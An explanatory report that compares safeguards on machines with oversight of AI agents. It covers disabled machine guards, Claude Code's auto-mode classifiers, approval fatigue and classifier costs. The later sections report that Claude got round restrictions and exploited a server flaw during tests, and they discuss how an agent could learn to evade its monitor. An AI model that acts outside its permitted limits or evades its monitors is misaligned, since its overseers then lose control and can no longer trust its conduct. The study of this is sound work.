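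| Accept an escape that is safe for only 3 seconds | Another escape will exist when the 3 seconds are over | Tests in the conditions of use, including sudden changes |
| Use a learned switching rule | Training found a safe rule | Enough test runs to rule out the accident rate that matters |
| Brake at 35 metres instead of 50 when the car needs 40 to stop | The car can stop in 35 metres | None exists, so this is loosening |

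The assumption can be hard to spot when a setting's name doesn't suggest that it affects safety. Luo and colleagues' takeover rule adds a weighted speed score to a weighted collision-risk score. The team avoided changing the weight on risk because that could harm safety, but tuned the weight on speed. Only the ratio between the two weights affects a takeover, so doubling the weight on speed has the same effect as halving the weight on risk.

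Engineers can check a change by listing the situations that the new rule allows and the old one did not, then simulating the fallback from each under the worst conditions the guarantee covers. For gatekeeper, the simulation should start the fallback at the planned handover. Simulation can expose a bad change but cannot replace a proof, because a thousand successful runs from randomly chosen situations would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

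Waymo's change at dark traffic lights assumes that a car with information about a blackout can handle more junctions on its own. Outsiders cannot yet test this assumption because Waymo has not released its remote assistants' past answers.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

When a fallback takes over too often, engineers should find out why before choosing a fix, since a fix for the wrong cause adds complexity and may not make takeovers less frequent.

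| Cause of excess caution | Typical sign | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback keeps control too long | Few takeovers, but a large share of time under the fallback | A hand-back rule based on distance or simulation | A takeover rule that stays active |
| The main controller gives risky commands | Replay shows that many takeovers were needed | Retraining with penalties | An accurate simulator and tests in new surroundings |
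| The monitor allows for any command | Takeovers while the main controller is already turning away | Checking the actual command | Commands that cannot change between checks |
| The proved region is too small | The fallback recovers easily when simulated from the takeover point | Proofs on demand | An accurate model and time for the proofs |
| The monitor tests only an immediate takeover | The main controller's path is clear but the escape is blocked | Gatekeeper | Reliable predictions several seconds ahead |
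| The fallback is weak or unsuitable | Takeovers begin far from the hazard, or leave the machine in the way | A stronger fallback, or several | A proof for each one, if the guarantee is to last |
| The rule assumes bad conditions or poor sensors | Takeovers begin just as early in good conditions | Measuring the conditions, or better sensors | Measurements that arrive before the machine needs them |
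| A hand-designed rule still wastes safe opportunities | Takeovers remain frequent after the other remedies | A learned switching rule | Extensive tests, or a proved check underneath |

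## Judging whether operators will disable a safeguard

A safeguard can prevent more harm than it costs and still leave its operator worse off. Suppose takeovers cost a firm $2 for every hour a machine runs, and the safeguard averts $4.50 an hour of expected harm (the cost of each possible accident multiplied by its probability). The firm bears only 30% of that harm, because injured workers, bystanders and public services bear the rest. The safeguard saves the firm $1.35 an hour, so the firm would gain 65 cents an hour by disabling it, while exposing everyone else to $3.15 an hour of expected harm.

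These numbers are illustrative, but the same sum applies to any safeguard. An operator gains by disabling it if

C > sH + F

where C is the hourly cost of takeovers, H is the expected harm averted per hour, s is the share of that harm that the operator bears, and F is the expected penalty per hour for running without the safeguard. With no penalty, the firm in the example gains by disabling the safeguard unless it bears at least 44% of the harm.

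| Change to the example | Takeovers cost the firm | The safeguard saves the firm | The firm does better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $1.35 | Disabling it ($0.65) |
| Liability law raises the firm's share of the harm to 50% | $2.00 | $2.25 | Keeping it ($0.25) |
| Insurance at a flat premium cuts the share to 10% | $2.00 | $0.45 | Disabling it ($1.55) |
| A regulator adds an expected penalty of $1 an hour | $2.00 | $2.35 | Keeping it ($0.35) |
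| Engineers cut the cost of takeovers by 40% | $1.20 | $1.35 | Keeping it ($0.15) |
| The firm thinks accidents are half as likely as they are | $2.00 | $0.68 | Disabling it ($1.32), or so it believes |

Liability raises s because it makes the operator compensate other people. Insurance with a flat premium lowers s, while a premium that rises after each claim restores some of it. Regulation mainly adds F. For example, a $5,000 fine adds $1 an hour if an inspector catches the firm once in every 5,000 hours of running without the safeguard.

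The last row is realistic, at least for individual workers. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examined 202 German machines with disabled safeguards. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the resulting danger at 4.2 on average, while the people who ran the machines rated it at 2.5. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since a worker who has run a machine this way a thousand times without an accident comes to expect none.

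A firm and its workers can also reach different answers. The firm loses output when a machine stops, but a worker on an hourly wage may only be frustrated by the delay. The worker also suffers most of the physical harm. So anyone who uses this calculation has to do it separately for each person who could switch the safeguard off.

### How often people disable machine guards

The most detailed surveys cover factory machines. Many safeguards on these machines stop them when someone opens a door or breaks a light beam, much like a robot's protective stop.

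The most quoted figure comes from the same German study, whose respondents estimated that, on average, just under 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily disabled. In 2004, Apfeld and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires, mostly through training courses for people from metalworking firms. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other staff and managers.

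Sources differ on what the 37% refers to. In a press release, DGUV, the umbrella organization of Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies it to machines. But in the questionnaire, which DGUV also publishes, respondents were asked for the share of protective devices. The two shares can differ widely. If ten machines have four devices each and workers have disabled one device on every machine, 25% of the devices are disabled but all of the machines are affected.

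The figure is also an opinion, although others have repeated it as a measurement. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Safety Minute* (2020) states that employees disable one-third of all safety devices. Nobody had counted the disabled devices, and the researchers ruled out inspecting every firm because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000. Safety specialists employed by the firms gave a lower estimate than the whole group, just under a third. The 202 inspected machines can't show what share of safeguards are disabled, because inspectors filled in that questionnaire only when they had found a disabled safeguard.

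#### The newer survey

The insurers repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, this time asking about machines. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that 839 people estimated, on average, that 27.2% of machines had disabled safeguards.

| | 2004 survey | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940, mostly inspectors and safety specialists | 839, mostly safety specialists |
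| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All |
| Recruited through | Training courses and inspection services | Trade fairs, seminars, trade press and social media |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently or temporarily disabled | Just under 37% | 27.2% (10% permanently, 17.2% temporarily) |

This is not good evidence of a fall from 37% to 27%. In wood and metal processing, the newer estimate was 39.6% of machines. If every machine had the same number of devices, disabling 37% of the devices would affect at least 37% of the machines, so the two results for metalworking are close. However, 57% of respondents thought that fewer people disabled safeguards than ten years earlier, and 19% thought that more did.

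The newer survey has its own biases. People who answer an advertisement about disabled safeguards may have seen more of them than most. But more than half of the respondents worked in or for companies with at least 250 employees, which may have lowered the overall estimate. The estimate was 23.1% for those companies and 37.1% for firms with fewer than 50 employees. Individual estimates varied widely.

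About a quarter of the respondents knew of an accident at their company caused by a disabled safeguard. *GERMANY* (2022), from EUROGIP, a French organization that follows workplace risks, reports an estimate that disabled safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

### Assessing the incentive in advance

A survey can't tell an engineer whether people will disable one particular safeguard. DGUV's research institute therefore developed a method that examines what people would gain from doing so. The method is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. The standard's current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). DGUV also offers the method as a free web application, which it describes in DGUV's *MaSeM*. Someone who knows the machine works through four steps:

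1. List the machine's operating modes and every task that people do inside the protected area.
2. For each task, check that the machine allows it in that mode and that a person can do it without disabling the safeguard.
3. Rate each benefit of disabling the safeguard, such as faster work or a better view, as none, minor or significant.
4. Read off the incentive. It is low if there is no benefit and present if there is any. It is high if a task is not allowed in that mode or is impossible with the safeguard on, and the machine's design then has to change.

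Suppose a robot stops whenever anyone enters its cell, but a worker sometimes has to watch the arm move to find the cause of a jam. The worker can't do this with the safeguard on, and so has a strong incentive to disable it, even if jams are so rare that the stops cost only a few cents an hour. An average hourly cost, like the $2 in the operator's sum, would not reflect this incentive. The remedy is a mode in which the arm moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a switch.

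According to *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), German law requires firms to treat a machine as unsafe, and bars them from operating it, if operators have a high incentive to disable its safeguards.

#### Trials in four Canadian firms

Haghighi (2020), in *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*, extended the method for machines already in use. The user checks each safeguard against 72 possible incentives, which cover ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine itself and the company's attitude to safety. Each gets a rating of no effect, slight or significant. The tool then reports how likely people are to bypass the safeguard:

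| Rating | What it requires |
|---|---|
| High | People already bypass the safeguard, and at least half of the incentives found are significant |
| Significant | People already bypass it, and fewer than half are significant |
| Moderate | Nobody bypasses it yet, but there is at least one incentive |
| Low | There are no foreseeable incentives |

Five safety practitioners tried the tool on 18 machines and 37 activities at four Quebec manufacturers, each with 60 to 700 employees. In the feedback questionnaire, 82% of their clear yes-or-no answers were favourable, but one company did not consider the tool appropriate for estimating how likely bypassing is.

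The tool is better at organizing a discussion than at predicting which safeguards people will bypass. Its top two ratings apply only to safeguards that people already bypass. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* lists results for 46 combinations of activity and safeguard, and in 20 of them people were already bypassing the safeguard. The tool rated 24 of the other 26 as moderate, which gives an engineer almost no help in judging which safeguard people will disable next. Those 24 include a protective curtain on a lathe with one incentive to bypass it and a light curtain on a press with 40.

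The trials also did not follow the machines over time. To test whether the ratings predict bypassing, researchers would have to rate safeguards that are still in use and check a year later which ones people had disabled. Until someone does that, the original German method is the better choice for a new fallback, because it does not need evidence of past bypassing.

### Test cars, driver aids and drones

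#### Uber's test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that two safeguards that might have helped were inactive or delayed.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its self-driving system was in control. The stated reasons were that the two systems' radars could interfere and that the brakes were not built to choose between conflicting commands, not that takeovers were disruptive.

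Uber had also built a one-second delay into its own system's emergency response, this time because of false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the person at the wheel time to act. The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and failed to predict their path. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay took up one full second of that time. The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could soften a crash but not prevent it.

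Investigators named the inattention of the test driver, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced false alarms by relying more on a driver whose attention it monitored poorly. After the crash, the company removed the delay and let Volvo's braking run alongside its own system.

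In the report's terms, Uber disabled the first safeguard and loosened the second. The delay spared Uber unneeded braking on every test drive, but a pedestrian suffered the worst of the harm.

#### Which driver aids people leave on

Private drivers also choose whether to leave the safeguards in their own cars on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, checked the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. In its 2017 results, front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping aids were on in only 51%.

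Annoyance is a plausible reason for the difference. A lane-keeping aid may beep or tug at the wheel many times on one trip, while automatic braking rarely acts. But in many cars automatic braking comes back on at every start, so a driver who dislikes it has to switch it off each time. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from annoyance and how much from the default setting. Manufacturers have also redesigned many lane-keeping aids since then, so the 51% may be out of date.

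#### DJI's flight zones

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to block its drones from taking off in restricted zones, such as those around airports, unless the pilot had the zone unlocked. In January 2025, it replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It had made a similar change in several European countries a year earlier.

DJI said that the change returned control to pilots, who are legally responsible for their flights, and matched the approach of US regulators, who require most drones to broadcast their identity and position. It also said that the blocks had delayed commercial pilots and emergency services who had permission to fly, in effect arguing that many of the interventions were unneeded.

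The change moves the decision from the manufacturer to the pilot. A pilot who ignores a warning benefits from the flight, while aircraft passengers bear most of the risk. The broadcast requirement raises F, the expected penalty, by making the drone easier for the authorities to trace. Whether that makes up for removing the blocks depends on how often the authorities actually trace drones.

### Whether cost is the cause

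All of this is consistent with the claim that people disable burdensome safeguards, but several other causes could produce the same pattern. None of it is a proper test, which would vary how burdensome takeovers are on otherwise similar machines and record how often people disabled the safeguards.

#### Safeguards that get in the way of a task

When Apfeld and colleagues asked 940 respondents why people disable safeguards, 43% of the reasons concerned time, including working faster, pressure to perform and raising output. However, most respondents were specialists guessing at other people's motives.

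For the 202 inspected machines, however, respondents rated blocking the view of the work as a greater hindrance than slowing the machine (2.6 versus 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 4). Of 100 machines whose safeguards workers had disabled for automatic running, 60 had no safe provision for necessary manual work. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines whose safeguards were disabled for other tasks, such as setup. Accepting slower production would not have given workers on those machines a safe way to do the job.

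Poor design doesn't explain every case, because workers also disabled the safeguard on the remaining 40 and 19 machines, which had a safe method. Slower work was a common complaint about the milling machines and lathes in this group.

The ratings from the four Canadian firms allow a rough comparison between safeguards that people bypassed and those they left alone. The table shows how often practitioners identified three of the incentives.

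| Incentive | Bypassed safeguards (20) | Other safeguards (26) |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires removing the safeguard | 17 (85%) | 7 (27%) |
| The safeguard slows work or production | 10 (50%) | 5 (19%) |
| Managers order, tolerate, encourage or ignore bypassing | 11 (55%) | 17 (65%) |

Obstruction and slowness were both more common where people bypassed the safeguard, and obstruction was more common than slowness. But the practitioners knew which safeguards people were bypassing and may have looked harder for reasons in those cases. We can conclude little from the management row, because one company's practitioner gave every safeguard that rating, and 15 of the 17 cases in the last column came from that company.

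#### Pay by output

Workers on piece rates, who are paid for each item they produce, lose pay whenever production stops. Bender, Green and Heywood (2010), in *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury*, analysed surveys from 2000 and 2005 covering 34,044 European workers. Of those on piece rates, 14.4% reported that their work had caused injuries, compared with 7.5% of the others. A gap of about five percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for occupation, industry, hazards and other differences. Profit sharing and other bonuses less closely tied to output did not show the same pattern.

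This is consistent with the operator's calculation, but it doesn't show that piece-rate workers disable more safeguards. They may instead work faster or take fewer breaks. People who are less worried about risk may also be more likely to choose piece-rate jobs, and the surveys could not separate that from the effect of the pay.

#### Tolerant managers

In the newer German survey, half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a disabled safeguard. In companies that tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had disabled safeguards and 10.9% had permanently disabled ones, compared with 22.9% and 5.7% elsewhere. Accidents were also more common in these companies, at 36.8% compared with 17.9%.

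DGUV takes this as evidence of managers' "huge influence". But part of the link may come from how the survey measured tolerance. It asked whether a superior had known of a case, and a manager is more likely to come across one where workers disable many safeguards. Managers may also tolerate the practice because the safeguards reduce output they need. And the estimate was still 22.9% in companies that did not tolerate the practice, so strict managers alone do not prevent it.

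#### Weak enforcement

Random inspections provide better evidence of cause and effect than surveys do. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reports on a study of high-hazard industries in California, where the state chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Over the next four years, those workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower compensation costs than similar ones that were not inspected. Enforcement therefore appears to change how firms behave, but the study counted injuries rather than disabled safeguards, so the effect could have come from training or better equipment.

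#### Safeguards that stay on

If cost alone decided the matter, people would disable far more safeguards than they do. Even on the German estimates, nearly three-quarters of machines had all their safeguards working. The exceptions have different explanations:

- **The safeguard rarely interferes.** This probably explains why drivers leave automatic braking on, and why the F-16 pilots in interviews accepted automatic ground collision avoidance.
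- **It is hard to disable or barely noticeable.** Only 15% of respondents to the newer German survey said that people often or permanently disable devices such as light barriers, compared with 45% for movable guards. Light barriers interrupt the work less, but they are also harder to get round, so either could be the reason.
- **Changing it costs more than keeping it.** Firms have left oversized stop zones around robots because any change would require a new risk assessment.

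Waymo decided to have its cars request fewer confirmations after the San Francisco blackout. This is a clearer case of an operator loosening a safeguard because of the problems it caused, although Waymo changed the rule openly.

The evidence suggests that people tend to disable a safeguard when it obstructs a particular task, especially if disabling it is easy and nobody objects. Lost time is one such obstruction, but often not the main one. Someone who sets up a fallback should therefore look first for tasks it makes impossible, then for frequent unneeded takeovers, and only then at the average time lost per hour. The machine should also record when the safeguard is off. In the newer German survey, 72% of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards, including control systems that detect when someone has disabled one.

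### Whether cost deters firms from adopting safeguards

Buying a safeguard and leaving it on are separate decisions, often made by different people. A safeguard that nobody disables can still be too expensive for most firms to install, because a buyer also has to count the purchase price. Suppose a safeguard saves $1.35 an hour and engineers have cut the cost of takeovers to $1.20 an hour. A firm that already has the safeguard does better by keeping it. But if the equipment costs $6,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, it adds 60 cents an hour. That brings the total to $1.80, which is more than the safeguard saves, so a firm without one would not buy it.

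Apfeld and colleagues recommended light curtains and smart cameras in place of some mechanical guards because they interrupt work less, but noted that some firms considered the price out of proportion to the danger or to the cost of the machine. Contactless devices also can't stop parts that fly out of a machine. In the newer German survey, 34% of respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees said that their companies considered the risk of safeguards being disabled when choosing which machines to buy, compared with 65% from large companies.

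For robots, the evidence is weaker, since no survey shows how many firms keep a fence because the alternative would be too slow.

#### The Oregon study

The largest study of whether safety is good for business covers whole workplaces rather than particular safeguards. In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. They counted a workplace as unsafe if its workers had made disabling injury claims, usually for injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days. They counted an organization as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

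Organizations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the research team had expected the opposite, because safe workplaces should attract and keep better staff. The advantage depended on the kind of firm:

- Large, older firms gained most. Among firms with more than 100 employees, those with claims did better until the claims exceeded about $9 million a quarter, which almost never happens.
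- Firms with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing.
- High claims were more likely to harm small, young or fast-growing firms.

These results fit the operator's calculation if large firms bear only a small share of the harm from injuries. In *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, Rosbach reports that the researchers think paying small fines can be cheaper than providing a safe workplace.

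The study does not show that neglecting safety makes a firm last longer, because the researchers could not tell from the data why firms with claims survived. A busy firm may have both more injuries and better prospects. The researchers allowed for growth, output per worker, staff turnover and industry, but had to use indirect measures for some of these. A longer-lived firm also has more years to record an injury, so the result depends on how well the analysis dealt with timing. And a firm that has spent nothing on safety can still have no claims because it is lucky or its work is harmless.

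The journal publisher's summary, *Safe work protocols can increase the likelihood the business will fail* (2020), adds that inspections improve safety only in the short term. That is hard to reconcile with the California experiment, in which injury claims stayed lower over four years. The California result is more convincing here because the state picked the workplaces at random.

The Oregon study undermines a common argument that firms will adopt safeguards out of self-interest because safety always pays. It may pay for a small firm that one serious accident could ruin, but a large firm that can absorb many claims has less reason to buy a safeguard unless liability, insurance or regulation makes it bear more of the harm.

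## What the evidence implies for oversight of AI agents

The trade-off between lost work and averted harm also applies to AI agents, language models that act on a user's behalf by running commands, editing code or filling in web forms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a log of its agents' mistakes. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, or tried to alter a live database. Developers therefore give agents safeguards that resemble a machine's runtime fallback.

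### How the parts correspond

| Part | On a machine | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Fast but unverified driving or flight software | The agent |
| Monitor | A program that checks whether the machine is still recoverable | A classifier (an AI model that judges each request or action), or a prompt asking the user to approve |
| Fallback | A simpler controller or a stop | Refusing, pausing, or handing the request to a weaker model |
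| Recoverable set | States from which the fallback can keep the machine safe | Roughly, situations in which someone can still undo the damage |
| Disabling | Switching the safeguard off | Letting the agent act without any check |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or change to a file. Its newer "auto mode" gives most of that work to a classifier:

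1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked.
2. So do edits inside the project folder, because version control keeps earlier copies that the user can restore.
3. A quick classifier checks almost every other action before it runs, and blocks it if in doubt.
4. If the quick check objects, a slower one reasons about the same action and makes the final decision.
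5. After a block, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. If no user is present, the program shuts down.

Two lessons from machines apply well to AI agents. The monitor checks each command before it takes effect, an approach that also let Yang and colleagues avoid much of the caution in SOTER's rule. The agent regains control immediately, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of the loss of the whole session.

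### Where the comparison fails

Engineers can mark the buildings a drone must avoid on a map, but there is no agreed list of states an agent must avoid. The same command can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if the destination is the team's private store and a leak if it is public. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Predicting the consequences better would not have prevented those misses.

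Without a defined safe set, developers cannot prove that an agent will stay safe, so they measure error rates on samples instead. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic had collected from real sessions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The fallback has not been proven safe either. When the fallback is a weaker model, it is safer mainly because it can do less harm.

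Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it halts halfway through moving a customer database, some records may be in the new system and others in the old one. In this respect an agent is more like a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't simply stop in flight, than a robot arm. Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing the work into reversible steps and checking before each step begins.

The hardest difference to deal with is that an agent may adapt to its monitor, while a wall in a drone's path does not. Anthropic instructs a blocked agent to look for a safer path rather than a way around the block, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions. Training could make this worse. Phan and colleagues improved their rover by penalizing commands that would have caused a takeover. If a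 developer trained an agent in the same way, takeovers would fall whether the agent learned to avoid harm or only to avoid what its classifier recognizes as harm.

A developer can tell the two apart only with test cases that played no part in the training. Anthropic used a similar check on the classifier itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses in auto mode, and after Anthropic strengthened it, Apollo tested it again on cases Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the classifier then caught about half of the cases it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

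### What safety classifiers cost

The most detailed figures on overhead come from classifiers that guard against misuse by users rather than mistakes by agents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained to read requests and answers and block help with making weapons of mass destruction. Later versions had much less overhead.

| Version | Refusals | Added computing | Sample |
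|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | About 44% of traffic | Not given, but high | Claude.ai users |
| Improved version | About 1.74% of traffic | Not given | Claude.ai users |
| Chemical weapons only, early 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Redesigned version, January 2026 | 0.05% of queries | About 1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 |

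Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says the prototype "might not be practical to deploy". The team then widened the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations in 5,000, too few to be statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the amount of computation required fell so far. A probe, a simple calculation on activity already present inside the model, screens all traffic with almost no added computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier for a closer look. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the probe never refuses anything on its own.

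Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. That overstates the improvement, because 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations and 0.05% is a share of all queries. Cunningham and colleagues also compared the old and new designs by share of production queries, and on that measure refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. An intermediate design refused only 0.036% but needed eight times as much computing as the final one. The saving in computing is well supported, though. The new design uses 3.5% of the computing that the old one did, which reduces the overhead from 23.7% to a little under 1%.

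The 0.05% comes from shadow running and includes any requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so the share of false refusals was lower. But it is an average over all users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student may be refused far more often than the average user.

#### A weaker model as the fallback

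In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a fallback that resembles Simplex more closely. When classifiers flag a request on certain topics, such as cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers conservatively, expecting them to flag some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many queries and the new classifiers cover more topics.

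How much performance a user loses depends on the type of work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers detect the subject and Opus 4.8 takes over. A security specialist therefore loses nearly all of Fable 5's advantage.

The loss was smaller on a broader test, Agents' Last Exam. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and that the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have done as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, the fallback lowered the overall pass rate by less than one percentage point. But the diverted tasks were on different subjects and may have been easier or harder, so measuring the real loss would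 require a run without the safeguards.

Agents may also trigger more fallbacks than people who only chat. Anthropic's classifiers for its Opus 5 models check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so Anthropic warns that content the user never typed can cause a fallback. An agent that reads 200 web pages gives the classifiers many more chances to raise a false alarm than a short chat does.

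In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with safeguards that intervene less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. These figures cover all interventions, so readers can't tell from them how many were false alarms or whether the new version misses more hazards. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and accepted that the safeguards would still block some harmless work.

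### How users treat approval prompts

An approval prompt makes the user the monitor. Users approved 93% of prompts in Claude Code according to Anthropic's first post on auto mode, and 97% according to the one from August 2026. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. The low stakes are a weaker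 explanation for the decline within a session, which suggests that each unneeded prompt makes the next one less effective.

Many users have stopped answering prompts altogether. In June 2026:

- 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.
- 62% of users had bypassed the prompts at some point or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

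These figures describe what users actually did, unlike the German estimates for machine guards, but they don't show how much of the bypassing was dangerous. A developer who runs an agent on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it may have good reason to turn the prompts off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than unsafe, but the difference suggests that people read a question when it comes rarely and concerns the whole task.

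#### Replacing the prompts with a classifier

Anthropic measured auto mode's two checks on its own employees' sessions and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed (52 real dangerous actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed (1,000 artificial data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes 95% of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. Without it, auto mode would hardly be usable, because a session returns to manual approval after 20 blocks. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, false alarms alone would reach that limit in about 235 checked actions. The slower check lowers the rate to 0.4%, which raises that number to about 5,000.

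Even so, most blocks may be unneeded because, as with machines, real danger is rare. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one block in six stops a dangerous action. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce the same figure in sessions of about 26 checked actions, even if none were dangerous.

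Evidence from real use favours auto mode but is weaker than the experimental evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

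At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned of a small effect on cost and speed. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers and stopped charging them for the classifier's computing, which removes one reason to turn it off.

### Anthropic's suspension of live web access

In October 2026, Anthropic adopted a far more restrictive safeguard by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around limits on what it could fetch or read. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

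Anthropic already had a more selective safeguard. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from late August, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The October decision works more like a very low speed limit than a takeover, because it prevents harmless and harmful visits to live websites alike. It would reduce both the number of takeovers and what the tests can cover.

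The main drawback of the suspension is that restricted tests may miss faults that customers discover later, because saved or simulated pages differ from the live web. Whether the suspension makes agents safer overall therefore depends on how closely those pages match the live web.

The decision shows that a developer will sometimes accept an expensive safeguard, but the circumstances made this one easier to accept. The decision followed several incidents, including more serious ones that Anthropic had reported in July and September, and it applied to internal tests, where no paying customer lost a service.

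Other responses take staff time, which percentages of added computing don't include. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers have long used the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by making a system safe instead of building the most capable version it can. If an unsafeguarded system is worth $100 to its users and the safe version is worth $90, the tax is 10%. Nobody has a reason to skip the safety work if the tax is zero, while a 100% tax means the safe version is useless. The term is broader than the performance tax of a runtime fallback because it also covers research, delays and any abilities a model loses in safety training.

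A developer whose safety measures add a lot of expense or make its system perform much worse may lose customers to a competitor whose measures don't. People who want safe systems can therefore either reduce these burdens or make sure that every developer bears them.

The classifier figures support the hope that engineers can reduce the safety tax. Within about a year, the added computing for one kind of safeguard fell from 23.7% to about 1%, while the safeguard became harder to defeat. These figures don't show that the whole tax is small, because they cover a narrow set of forbidden topics and leave out the engineers' time. The tax can also rise again with each more capable model, as it did when Fable 5 launched with conservative settings.

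Whether auto mode saves or adds work depends on the alternative. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, developers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Part of that may be because keen users adopted it first. But a gain is plausible when the alternative is answering every prompt, because a better safeguard then saves more time than it takes. Compared with an agent that nobody checks, auto mode still takes some extra time and computing, and a quarter of sessions started with the prompts off.

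### Whether competition will remove costly oversight

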